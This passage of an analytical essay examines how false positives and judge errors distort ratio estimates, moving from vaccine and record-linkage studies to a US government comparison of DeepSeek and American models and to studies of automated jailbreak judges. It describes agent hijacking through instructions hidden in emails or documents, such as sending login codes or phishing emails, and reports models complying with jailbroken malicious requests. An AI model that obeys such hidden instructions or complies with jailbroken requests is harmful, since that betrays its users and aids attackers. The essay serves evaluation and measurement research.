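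*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* uses simulations to test how much a specificity of 0.99 matters. The simulated studies recruit people who seek a test because they have symptoms, then compare the odds of a positive result between the vaccinated and the unvaccinated. Each study has 10,000 people, with seven vaccinated for every three unvaccinated, and 20% of the unvaccinated have COVID-19. The researchers ran 1,000 studies for each of 16 scenarios. The true odds ratio was 0.1 or 0.2, the specificity was 0.99 or 1.00, and the sensitivity was 0.925 or 0.975 and could differ between the two groups.

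In this paper, "bias" means the estimated odds ratio divided by the true one, so a value of 1 means no bias. A protective vaccine has an odds ratio below 1, and a bias above 1 moves the estimate towards 1, which makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. The median bias was negligible (1.01 to 1.03) with perfect specificity and equal sensitivity, but it ranged from 1.08 to 1.38 with a specificity of 0.99. With a bias of 1.38, a true odds ratio of 0.1 is estimated as 0.138, so a vaccine that is 90% effective appears to be 86% effective.

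Both ends of the range come from scenarios in which sensitivity differed between the groups, so false positives do not explain all of it. But with perfect specificity, unequal sensitivity gave a median bias of only 1.09 in one direction and 0.96 in the other, so most of the 1.38 must come from false positives. They have this much effect because so few vaccinated people are really ill. If 20% of the unvaccinated are ill and the odds ratio is 0.1, only about 2.4% of the vaccinated are ill, and a specificity of 0.99 adds almost one percentage point of false cases.

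The paper also reanalyses a study from Ontario, where 57 of 3,874 vaccinated people and 51,220 of 302,761 unvaccinated people tested positive. Uncorrected, these numbers give an effectiveness of 92.5%. If the test's specificity was about 0.99, around 38 of the 57 positives among the vaccinated could be false, and the corrected effectiveness in the paper's table is 96.4% (its text gives 97.3%). With a specificity of 0.999, the table gives 93.0%. The paper concludes that published estimates should be relatively robust because the standard test is highly specific. That is reasonable for effectiveness, which changes by at most a few points, but when effectiveness rises from 92.5% to 96.4%, the odds ratio falls from 0.075 to 0.036, and the reduction in the odds of disease goes from 13-fold to 28-fold.

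The same paper remarks in passing that relative risks are unbiased if errors are equal in both groups, but that is true only if specificity is perfect. In the record-linkage example from Moore and colleagues, the error rates are identical in both groups, yet a true ratio of 2 becomes 1.46. The event occurs in 500 of 5,000 people exposed to a risk factor and in 250 of 5,000 unexposed people. The linkage finds 90% of these events, or 450 and 225, but it also wrongly assigns an event to 5% of the people who had none, 225 exposed and about 238 unexposed. The totals are 675 and about 463, which gives the ratio of 1.46.

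Real linkages can be much more accurate. Moore and colleagues also describe a study that matched Australian prisoners to a national death index. In a check on prisoners whose fate was known, the matching identified 275 of the 311 who had died and wrongly reported 23 of the 7,558 living prisoners as dead, a specificity of 99.7%. In the main study, about 12% of the men with a history of psychiatric admission had died, compared with about 6% of the others. Correcting for linkage errors raises the ratio of these death rates only from 2.03 to 2.09, because the false-positive rate is about a twentieth of the lower death rate. If deaths had been a hundred times rarer in both groups, the same linkage would have given a ratio of about 1.17.

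### From typhoid inoculation to a general result

Greenwood and Yule (1915), in *The Statistics of Anti-typhoid and Anti-cholera Inoculations*, discuss a committee's figures on soldiers inoculated against typhoid. One criticism was that the committee had excluded cases of paratyphoid, a similar fever caused by different bacteria. Greenwood and Yule reply that all bacteriologists accept the exclusion. In one arrangement of the data, 56 of 10,378 inoculated men and 272 of 8,936 others caught typhoid, so the rate was 5.6 times as high among the others. If another 1% of each group had caught paratyphoid and the committee had counted those cases, the ratio would have been 2.6.

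In 1954, Irwin Bross showed mathematically that misclassification can badly bias estimates based on proportions. Mote and Anderson (1965), in *An Investigation of the Effect of Misclassification*, quote him on the difficulty of complex diagnoses and note that classifying people as "alive" or "dead" carries almost no risk of error. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias* (1975) examined realistic error rates from medical screening. It attributes most of the bias in two-group comparisons to false positives, and especially to differences between the groups' false-positive rates. Copeland's figure on risk ratios appeared in 1977, and Rogan and Gladen's correction in 1978.

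De Smedt and colleagues point out that errors in vaccine studies may be unequal because people who readily see a doctor are more likely to be vaccinated and also more likely to get a correct diagnosis.

### Stricter definitions and the cases they miss

Hansen recommends definitions that minimize false cases, even if they miss more true ones, because cases missed at the same rate in both groups cancel out of the ratio. For example, a COVID-19 study could count only patients whose main diagnosis on admission was COVID-19. It would miss some patients whom the virus put in hospital but whose records list another condition first.

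Laboratory confirmation also reduces false positives, but how well it does so depends on how a trial combines its tests. *Impact of Case Definitions on Efficacy Estimation in Clinical Trials* (Hahn, Frickmann and Zautner, 2020) compares two trials with opposite rules. A trial of a gel to prevent HIV counted a woman as infected only if all four tests were positive. One test has a sensitivity of 0.985, so the rule could miss a few infections, but it would produce practically no false positives.

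The other trial tested faecal transplants against recurrent infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. It counted a relapse if a patient had diarrhoea and any one of three stool tests was positive. Hahn and colleagues calculate from the test's published error rates that this rule would miss almost no relapses but had a specificity of only 0.927. Correcting for the false positives raises the treatment's estimated efficacy from 73% to 82%, but also widens the 95% interval enough to include zero.

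If the trial had required all three tests to be positive, the same error rates would imply a specificity above 0.9999 and a sensitivity of about 0.925. The trial would have missed about one relapse in 13 and recorded almost no false relapses. This calculation assumes that the three tests err independently, which is doubtful when one test is repeated on one patient. The assumption is also doubtful when the same judge is run three times on an output, since whatever misled it once may mislead it again.

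Testing everyone is often too expensive. *Using validation sets for outcomes and exposure to infection* describes confirmation by culture (growing the germ from a sample) as costly and difficult, but shows that confirming a small subset of cases can be enough to correct the estimate from a large influenza vaccine trial.

Another option is adjudication, in which experts review the suspected cases and discard the false ones. *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data* says that researchers studying vaccine side effects can review all presumed cases and repeat the analysis with the confirmed ones. Reviewers cannot recover cases that the first definition missed, and they may discard true cases that have poor records. For models A and B and the judge with f = 1%, adjudication would mean reading the 2,979 flagged outputs instead of all 200,000. Reviewers who made no mistakes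 would keep 900 outputs from A and 90 from B, which restores the ratio of ten.

Sartwell had described the trade-off in 1953 in *Problems of Identification of Cases of Chronic Disease*. Most diseases range from barely noticeable to fatal, and a researcher who counts only the more severe cases will make fewer false diagnoses but miss more real cases. Sartwell usually preferred a middle ground, because a strict definition can introduce its own bias. If a study of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, counted only cases confirmed by biopsy, towns whose hospitals perform many biopsies would seem to have more of the disease. The share of cases missed would then differ between towns, so it would no longer cancel out when the towns were compared.

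Sartwell also thought a study could often go ahead despite a diagnostic error of 15% or 20%. In an example from the same paper, about 18% of the death certificates classified as multiple sclerosis recorded a different disease. If 18% of the listed cases in the lower-risk group are false, precision there is 82%, and roughly four fifths of the ratio's excess over 1 remains.

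## The US government's comparison of DeepSeek and American models

The vaccine studies give counts of cases, so anyone can recalculate their ratios, but this is harder to do for a prominent comparison of AI models. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compares how easily attackers can misuse the models. Its main figures are for R1-0528, which it calls DeepSeek's most secure model.

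One figure is about agent hijacking. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as an email account, to carry out tasks. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that the agent will read, hoping that it follows them instead of the user's. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such hidden instructions than US frontier models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated this figure. The other figure is about jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's training to refuse it. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests and US reference models to 8%, a ratio of 11.75.

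| | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 12 times more likely, on average | 94% against 8% |
| Compared with | "evaluated U.S. frontier models" | "U.S. reference models" |
| Number of attempts | announcement does not say | announcement does not say |
| Rate for each US model | announcement does not say | announcement does not say |
| How CAISI scored success | announcement does not say | announcement does not say |

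The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, but the announcement does not say which of them each comparison includes.

The choice matters because of gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who builds uncensored models, calls the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot reproduce, and did not compare DeepSeek with other open models. The second objection overlooks gpt-oss, though Hartford also says that the larger version of gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak. If gpt-oss were one of four equally weighted models that averaged 8%, it could have responded to at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. So either gpt-oss resisted this jailbreak at least about two-thirds of the time, or CAISI left it out of the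 average or gave it less weight.

### Dividing by 8%

Someone or something had to read each response to decide whether the model had complied. Suppose that a judge did this, that it caught every harmful response (Se = 1), and that it wrongly flagged the same share f of harmless responses from every model. The true rate is then (p − f) / (1 − f). The denominator cancels when one rate is divided by the other, so

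R = (94% − f) / (8% − f).

The values of f in the next table are illustrations, not findings about CAISI's scoring.

| Assumed f | True rate, R1-0528 | True rate, US models | Difference (points) | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 8.0% | 86.0 | 11.75 |
| 2% | 93.9% | 6.1% | 87.8 | 15 |
| 5% | 93.7% | 3.2% | 90.5 | 30 |
| 7% | 93.5% | 1.1% | 92.5 | 87 |
| 8% | 93.5% | 0 | 93.5 | no finite value |

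In every row, R1-0528 complied with almost every request and the US models with very few. As in the sildenafil trial, the difference changes little while the ratio varies enormously, so the direction and large size of the difference are much more reliable than the ratio.

False positives mainly affect the US models' side of the ratio because R1-0528 produced so few harmless responses for a judge to get wrong. At f = 8%, they account for about half a point of R1-0528's 94% and all of the US models' 8%. The effect therefore doesn't require f to be equal for the two groups. If f were 5% on the US responses and zero on R1-0528's, the true ratio would still be about 30.

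The actual f could well be close to zero, because most harmless responses in a test like this are probably refusals, which are usually easy to recognise. On the US responses, f also can't be much higher than the observed 8%. This rules out a judge like the one in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, unless it made fewer errors here.

Missed harm could make the true ratio smaller than 11.75. If the judge overlooked half of the US models' harmful responses, perhaps because they were partial or hedged, and made no false positives, the true US rate would be 16%. R1-0528's rate could not also double, because it was already 94%, so the ratio would be about 6.

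Rounding also affects the ratio. A reported 8% could be anything from 7.5% to 8.5%, and a reported 94% anything from 93.5% to 94.5%, so the uncorrected ratio lies between 11.0 and 12.6. At f = 7%, rounding alone could put the corrected ratio anywhere from 58 to 175. The number of requests has a larger effect on the uncorrected ratio. If the US figure came from 8 compliant responses in 100, its 95% interval would run from about 4% to 15%, and dividing 94% by those limits gives ratios from about 6 to 23. With 80 in 1,000, the ratios would run from about 9.5 to 14.5.

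The announcement also reports that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did, and both rates behind this ratio seem to be low. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek V3.1 did this in 12% of its Chinese responses and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for US models. With 3% as the US rate, the observed ratios are 4 and 1.7. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of innocent answers and missed none of the misleading ones, the true ratios would be 10 and 3. The false positives would also shrink the ratio between DeepSeek's Chinese and English rates, since the true rates would be about 10% and 3%.

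### Checking what the agent did

Hijacking can be easier to score than jailbreaking, because a hijacked agent does something a program can look for. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes earlier tests with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. Each scenario gives an agent a legitimate task from the user and hides a malicious task in the data the agent reads. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

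Suppose the hidden instruction is to send a login code to an attacker's address. After the run, a program can search the simulated outbox for a message to that address containing the code. An agent that ignored the attack would have no reason to send one, so the false-positive rate should be close to zero. A judge reading text has no such clear test and may mark a refusal as harmful because it contains alarming words. If CAISI scored the DeepSeek comparison with a program like this, false positives probably had little effect on the 12-fold ratio.

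Programs do make errors, though. A loosely written check might count any email to an outside address as a hijack, including one the user asked for. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo and fixed various bugs in its hijacking scenarios. Even a small error would affect the comparison between models. Ticong reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models, a ratio of about 9. If a bug caused a false positive in 1% of the runs without a hijack, the true ratio would be 12, and at 2% it would be 17.5.

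A program can also miss hijacks, for example when an agent accepts the malicious instruction but mistypes the address or fails to operate the email tool. Less capable agents probably fail this way more often, so the program's sensitivity may differ between models and not cancel out of the ratio. NIST found that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the American ones. If that made them worse at carrying out attacks, a program that counted only completed attacks would understate how often those models followed malicious instructions.

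Sometimes the program records the outcome correctly but the evaluator draws the wrong conclusion from it. CAISI found this in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which an agent proves success by submitting a secret string. CAISI's researchers read the transcripts and identified three instances in which GPT-5 had found a solution online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. The strings were right, but they didn't show that the models could do the hacking. A check for agent hijacking could mislead similarly if the agent took the forbidden action for some reason other than the attack.

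### The choice of attack

Even when every attempt is scored correctly, the measured hijacking rate depends on which attacks the evaluator tries. CAISI's January 2025 post describes tests of an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model using some of the user tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

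Such a change would lower the maximum possible ratio between two models' rates. The less safe model's rate can be up to nine times as high as the safer model's when the safer model's is 11%, but at most 1.23 times as high when it is 81%, because no attack succeeds more than 100% of the time. An evaluator who used old attacks could therefore report a large multiple between two models that a determined attacker would find almost equally easy to hijack.

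Allowing several attempts also tends to shrink the ratio. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 25 times at the rates Ticong gives for login codes would succeed at least once against 64% of US agents and practically all DeepSeek agents. The ratio would fall from about 9 to 1.6. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since some attacks keep failing. In CAISI's experiment with five malicious tasks, 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Whether one attempt or 25 is the better measure depends on how easily an attacker can try again.

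### Two ways to average

The phrase "on average 12 times more likely" could describe two calculations. One divides DeepSeek's average hijacking rate by the US models' average. The other finds the ratio for each malicious task and then averages the ratios. CAISI did not say in the announcement which one it used, and the two can give very different results, as this invented example shows.

| Malicious task | DeepSeek agent | US agent | Ratio |
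|---|---|---|---|
| Send phishing emails | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Send out a login code | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Run malware | 40% | 1% | 40 |

The average rates are 40% and 5.33%, so the ratio of averages is 7.5. The average of the three task ratios is 17.3, and most of that comes from the malware task, where the US agent hardly ever fails. The ratio of averages is a weighted mean of the same three ratios, with each task weighted in proportion to the US agent's rate on it. The malware task therefore gets a sixteenth of the weight in the ratio of averages, compared with a third in the average of the ratios.

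The average of ratios is therefore more sensitive to false positives. With f = 1% and Se = 1, it drops from 17.3 to 10.3, while the ratio of averages drops only from 7.5 to 6.5. It is also more sensitive to chance, because a few more or fewer successes on the task where they are rarest can change the whole result.

The average of ratios is undefined if the US agent never fails on one of the tasks. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in the CAISI evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model sent none. An evaluator who averaged ratios would have to drop that task or replace the zero with a small number, and the choice of number could determine the average. Pooling several US models, as the headline figure did, makes a zero less likely.

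If the 12 is a ratio of average rates, the US rate was at most about 8%, because DeepSeek's rate was at most 100%. Either way, a multiple this large is possible only when the safer models fail rarely.

Averaging over models can hide as much variation as averaging over tasks. An 8% average for four models could mean that each responded to 8% of the requests, or that three responded to 2% and one to 26%. In the second case, R1-0528's rate would be 47 times that of each of the first three models and less than four times that of the fourth. Ticong gives a range of 5% to 12% for the US models under public jailbreaks, which suggests a smaller spread. The range Ticong gives for DeepSeek is 95% to 100%, which excludes the announcement's 94%, so the two accounts may describe different sets of results.

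CAISI's choice of R1-0528 favoured DeepSeek, because CAISI compared the company's most secure model with an average of American ones. The other DeepSeek models presumably did worse.

### How CAISI reported later comparisons

CAISI's later evaluations rely less on single multiples. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) published results on capability and cost but no comparison of hijacking or jailbreaking. When it announced its results for the earlier models, CAISI said that one US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model. For V4 Pro, it gave a range across seven benchmarks, with the model costing from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

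The average of a set of cost ratios depends on which model's cost is the denominator, and reporting a range avoids having to choose one. At the ends of that range, V4 Pro cost 0.47 times as much as GPT-5.4 mini on one benchmark and 1.41 times as much on another. Those ratios average 0.94, which makes V4 Pro look 6% cheaper. Dividing GPT-5.4 mini's cost by V4 Pro's instead gives ratios of 2.13 and 0.71, which average 1.42 and make GPT-5.4 mini look 42% more expensive.

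CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, again covers hijacking and jailbreaking, this time for another Chinese model. It charts each model's attack success rates with standard errors, and its text gives no "times safer" figures. The hijacking test covered four malicious tasks, with the attack hidden in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the best of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success on another set.

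None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, so a ratio with its rate as the denominator is not finite. The text does not give the number of trials. If each of the 12 combinations had ten trials, a true rate of up to about 2.5% would still be consistent with no successes. CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. It also ran a harder test, in which an automated system kept developing new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Public attacks could not have revealed this difference if they rarely worked on any of these models.

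CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does not say whether a program or a judge scored the hijacking tests. It says that "model graders" decided whether each response to a malicious cyber request complied fully, but it does not give the graders' error rates. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the responses contained, because a jailbroken model may respond without providing anything useful. The announcement about R1-0528 reports only how often the models responded.

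There were only 30 cyber requests, so if each produced one response, a single response would change a model's compliance rate by 3.3 percentage points. If one model complied with 28 requests and another with one, the ratio of their rates would be 28. If the judge then wrongly flagged one of the safer model's other responses, the ratio would fall to 14, and a second wrong flag would lower it to about nine.

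The way CAISI chose jailbreaks could add to this problem. It tried 30 public ones and used the most effective for each model. Suppose a model refuses everything and a judge wrongly flags 2% of its refusals. In 30 requests, the judge would flag an average of 0.6 responses per jailbreak, but the highest count among the 30 jailbreaks would average about 2.6, or 8.5% of requests, making the floor about four times f. This happens only if the same responses are used to choose the jailbreak and measure its success, and the effect is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistakes under every jailbreak. CAISI avoided this in the hijacking test by using separate scenarios, but does not mention doing so for the cyber requests.

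CAISI tested the American models in July with the safeguards ordinary users encounter, including any filters the developer runs alongside the model. It tested the open-weight models on their own, as they would run on a user's servers. A ratio of the two groups' harm rates would therefore compare complete services with models without added filters. That comparison can help a company decide which to use, but it doesn't isolate how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

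CAISI has since described some security findings without giving numbers. In a post on agent hijacking, it says its DeepSeek evaluation showed that the models remained more vulnerable than leading American ones. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and reported that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop cyber exploits.

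## Jailbreak judges checked against human labels

CAISI does not say how often its graders wrongly flag a harmless response, but other researchers have compared similar judges with human readers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. One judge was a classifier HarmBench's developers trained to recognise harmful responses. The other three were small general-purpose language models, which Gao prompted to say whether a response complied with the request.

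Gao reports precision and sensitivity but not the false-positive rate, f, which can be calculated from the paper's counts. The three language models caught 47, 175 and 16 harmful responses. Dividing each count by that judge's sensitivity gives about 270 harmful responses, so the other 326 were harmless. The classifier's sensitivity was 0.974, so it caught 263 of the 270. Its precision was 0.835, so it must have flagged 315 responses, 52 of them wrongly. Its f is therefore 52 in 326, or 16%.

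The table's last column gives the precision each judge would have on a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% if the judge's sensitivity and f stayed the same.

| Judge | Correct flags | False flags | Sensitivity | f | Precision in the sample | Precision at a 0.1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 97.4% | 16.0% | 83.5% | 0.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 64.8% | 12.6% | 81.0% | 0.5% |
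| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 17.4% | 0.9% | 94.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 5.9% | 0.6% | 88.9% | 1.0% |

On 100,000 outputs from such a model, the classifier would correctly flag 97 and wrongly flag about 15,900. Its precision was high in Gao's sample only because 45% of those responses were harmful.

The observed harm rate for the same 596 responses is 53% with the classifier and 3% with Qwen2.5-3B. Gao did not tune the language models' prompts, so their low sensitivity may come partly from the prompt wording.

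Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over language models for scoring. But how much a judge shrinks the ratio depends on its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate (Se/f), which is about 6 for the classifier and 19 for Qwen2.5-7B. If model A's true harm rate is 1% and model B's is 0.1%, the classifier would reduce the tenfold difference to an observed ratio of 1.05. Qwen2.5-7B would reduce it to 1.16, even though it misses more than four in five harmful outputs. However, the estimate of Qwen2.5-7B's f rests on only three false flags, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.7%, and at the upper end Qwen2.5-7B would be hardly better than the classifier.

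### One classifier, two very different false-positive rates

The 16% describes responses to harmful requests, many of them from models under attack. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used the same classifier and a second judge, Granite Guardian, on 4 million responses from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It reports human labels for 500 responses, drawn separately from groups such as those both judges had flagged and those neither had. Scaling the results up to the full 4 million gives about 2,300 false flags from the classifier among 3.85 million harmless responses, so f is 0.06%, less than 1/250 of its value in Gao's sample.

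Several differences could contribute to this gap. Biroli's responses all came from one model and were at most 96 tokens long, or roughly 70 words. Biroli also counted partial or degraded harmful content as harmful, so fewer of the judge's flags counted as false. A judge's published f is weak evidence of its f on another set of outputs.

On the same responses, only 14% of Granite Guardian's flags were right, compared with 79% for the classifier. Granite's f works out to about 3.9%. Biroli had also estimated Granite's false-positive rate without human labels, by fitting a statistical model that assumed the same rate for every request, and got 0.3%. The labels showed that the rate varied between requests, so the estimate had captured only a small part of the false positives.

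*JailbreakBench* (2024) had already shown that a judge's agreement with human labels depends on the test material. It compared several judges on 300 examples, including 100 benign ones that resembled harmful ones. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 78% of the 300 examples, compared with 90% of Gao's responses.

### Error rates in other studies

Three people labelled 375 responses for *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026). The judge wrongly flagged 12 of the 135 harmless ones (8.9%) and missed 19 of the 240 harmful ones (7.9%). Because 64% of the sample was harmful, these errors nearly cancelled, and the judge's 233 flags were close to the correct 240. On a model with a true harm rate of 0.1%, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 9% of responses.

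In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge missed 3 of 186 harmful responses but flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones (13.7%). In all 43, the model clearly refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also describes a judge that labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals. So an evaluator can't assume that f is near zero just because almost all of a safe model's responses are refusals. A model that explains its refusals may also get more false flags than one that refuses in a single sentence.

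*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which harm was uncommon. Twenty models produced 1,435 responses to benign prompts. A majority vote of automated judges flagged 352 of them as harmful, about 7.8 times as many as people did, which implies that people flagged about 45. Even if the judges caught all 45, they wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless responses, and only 13% of their flags were right. The judges' flags gave a harm rate of 25%, compared with about 3% based on human labels.

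The highest false positive rate comes from an industry benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which uses a group of judges that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses and misses 16.4% of hazardous ones. Its developers chose this group because it had the best balance of errors among those they tried, and tuned it to miss as little harm as possible. They warn against treating the measured rates as precise, but consider the judges stable enough to grade systems relative to a fixed reference.

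If the error rates are the same for every system, such grading can rank systems correctly, but it can't measure how many times more often one produces harmful responses than another. A system that always produced harmful responses would have an observed rate of 83.6%, and one that never did would have 37.9%, so on average the observed rates of two systems could differ by at most a factor of 2.2. True rates of 1% and 0.1% would give an observed ratio of 1.01.

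Some judges rarely raise false alarms. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sampled 100 responses that its judge, GPT-4o-mini, had flagged and 100 that it hadn't. Human labels showed that one flag was wrong and that 13 of the unflagged responses were harmful. The judge therefore flagged 1 of the 88 harmless responses in the sample and 99 of the 112 harmful ones. These fractions aren't reliable estimates of f and sensitivity, because the sample had equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, while the full set may have contained far more of one than the other.

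If the judge had flagged 5% of all responses, every 10,000 responses would include 500 flagged ones, about 5 of them flagged wrongly, and 9,500 unflagged ones, about 1,235 of them harmful. The judge's f would then be 0.06% instead of 1.1%, and its sensitivity 29% instead of 88%. Both rates depend on the share of responses the judge flags in the full set, so a study that samples by the judge's label needs to report that share too.

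### Judges that do little better than a coin toss

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues reached a much bleaker conclusion in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested judges on responses from four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. An automated judge first screened the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged, because labelling the rest would have spent most of the budget on obvious refusals.

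The preprint reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages don't match the counts and appear to be swapped. The preprint also says that the number of responses falls as the harm score rises, which supports reading the harmful share as 22%. One passage gives a total of 6,442, but the two counts add up to 6,642, the total given in the conference abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

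On this reading, the screening judge's precision was 22%, so nearly four in five of its flags were wrong. Precision alone doesn't determine f, which also depends on how many responses the judge left unflagged. Assuming it missed no harm, its f would be about 0.8% if it flagged 1% of all responses and about 16% if it flagged 20%.

Schwinn and colleagues then ran four other judges on the labelled responses, including the HarmBench classifier. For this comparison, they selected 2,746 responses so that harmful and harmless ones were equally common for each combination of model and attack method. Many of the judges did little better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. On responses to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a judge flags a response didn't fix the low accuracy.

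These accuracies apply only to responses that one judge had already flagged. That screening removed nearly all plain refusals, which any judge would probably get right, and it can greatly lower a judge's measured accuracy. In a made-up example, two judges each wrongly flag 990 of 99,000 harmless outputs, so both have an f of 1%, and 600 of those errors are on the same outputs. If researchers test the second judge only on outputs that the first one flagged, it wrongly flags 600 of 990 harmless outputs, or 61%. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, its accuracy would be 65%, compared with about 99% on the full set.

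The study therefore doesn't show that judges fail half the time on ordinary traffic. But the judges' mistakes did overlap. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that combining judges is not enough to fix their errors.

Biroli's results are somewhat more encouraging. When Granite and the HarmBench classifier both flagged a response, they were right 88% of the time. But they agreed on only about 15% of the harmful responses that at least one of them flagged. Requiring agreement therefore removes false positives but greatly lowers sensitivity, which is acceptable for a ratio only if the loss of sensitivity is the same for both models.

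### The floor under repeated attempts

Many jailbreak tests allow repeated attempts at each request and count a success if the judge flags any of the responses. This gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. The probability that it leaves one harmless response unflagged is 1 − f. If its errors are independent, the probability that it leaves N harmless responses unflagged is (1 − f)^N. The false-positive floor is therefore

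1 − (1 − f)^N.

For f = 1% and N = 100, a model that never produced a harmful output would seem to fail on 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, of the requests.

Models A and B from the earlier example have true harm rates of 1% and 0.1% per attempt. The next table shows what happens when the same judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and f = 1%, scores up to 1,000 attempts at each request. It assumes every request is equally likely to produce a harmful response.

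| Attempts per request | Floor | Observed rate, model A | Observed rate, model B | True ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 10 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 17.4% | 10.4% | 9.6 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 85.2% | 66.5% | 6.7 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.6 | 1.00 |

The true ratio also falls, as it did with repeated hijacking attempts. At 100 attempts, though, model A actually fails on 63% of requests and model B on under 10%, while the judge reports 85% and 67%. To keep the floor at 1%, f would have to be about 0.01% with 100 attempts and about 0.0001% with 10,000.

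Biroli's data include a test on this scale, with 400 requests and 10,000 attempts at each. Granite flagged at least one response to every request, and the HarmBench classifier did so for 395 of them. The classifier's f is 0.06%, so its false positives alone would be expected to produce at least one flag on 99.8% of requests if they were spread evenly. On 39 requests, the two judges never flagged the same response. After so many attempts, either judge would therefore give a success rate near 100%, almost regardless of the model.

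In practice, errors are spread unevenly across requests, which lowers the floor. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of the responses to half the requests and none of the others, f would still average 1%, but the floor after 100 attempts would be 43% instead of 63%. The floor would still be high for the requests where the errors were concentrated. On the 20 requests that Biroli's model resisted best, Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses, which gives an even chance of at least one false success within 50 attempts.

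Repeated attempts can also change which attack method looks most effective. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the method with the highest reported success rate relied on many attempts. After they multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision, that method had the lowest rate.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag had a 22% chance of being right (a precision of 22%) and flags were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 71% for five flags and 92% for ten. Flags are not independent if the judge keeps making the same mistake on one request. Human readers checked 97 responses that only Granite had flagged, all to Biroli's 20 hardest requests, and found two harmful.

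An evaluator could also require several flags before counting a success. With f = 1% and 100 attempts, the chance of five or more false flags is 0.3%. But a five-flag threshold would usually miss a model that produced one or two harmful responses in 100 attempts, so it measures frequent failure rather than any failure.

### Correcting the ratio by reading the flags

Human review of the flags can recover the true ratio without an estimate of f. Consider the outputs that are both harmful and flagged. As a share of all outputs, they equal the observed rate times the judge's precision. They also equal the true rate times the judge's sensitivity. So

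p × precision = Se × π,

and therefore

π = p × precision / Se.

Dividing model A's true rate by model B's cancels Se if it is the same for both models, which leaves

R = (p_A / p_B) × (precision_A / precision_B).

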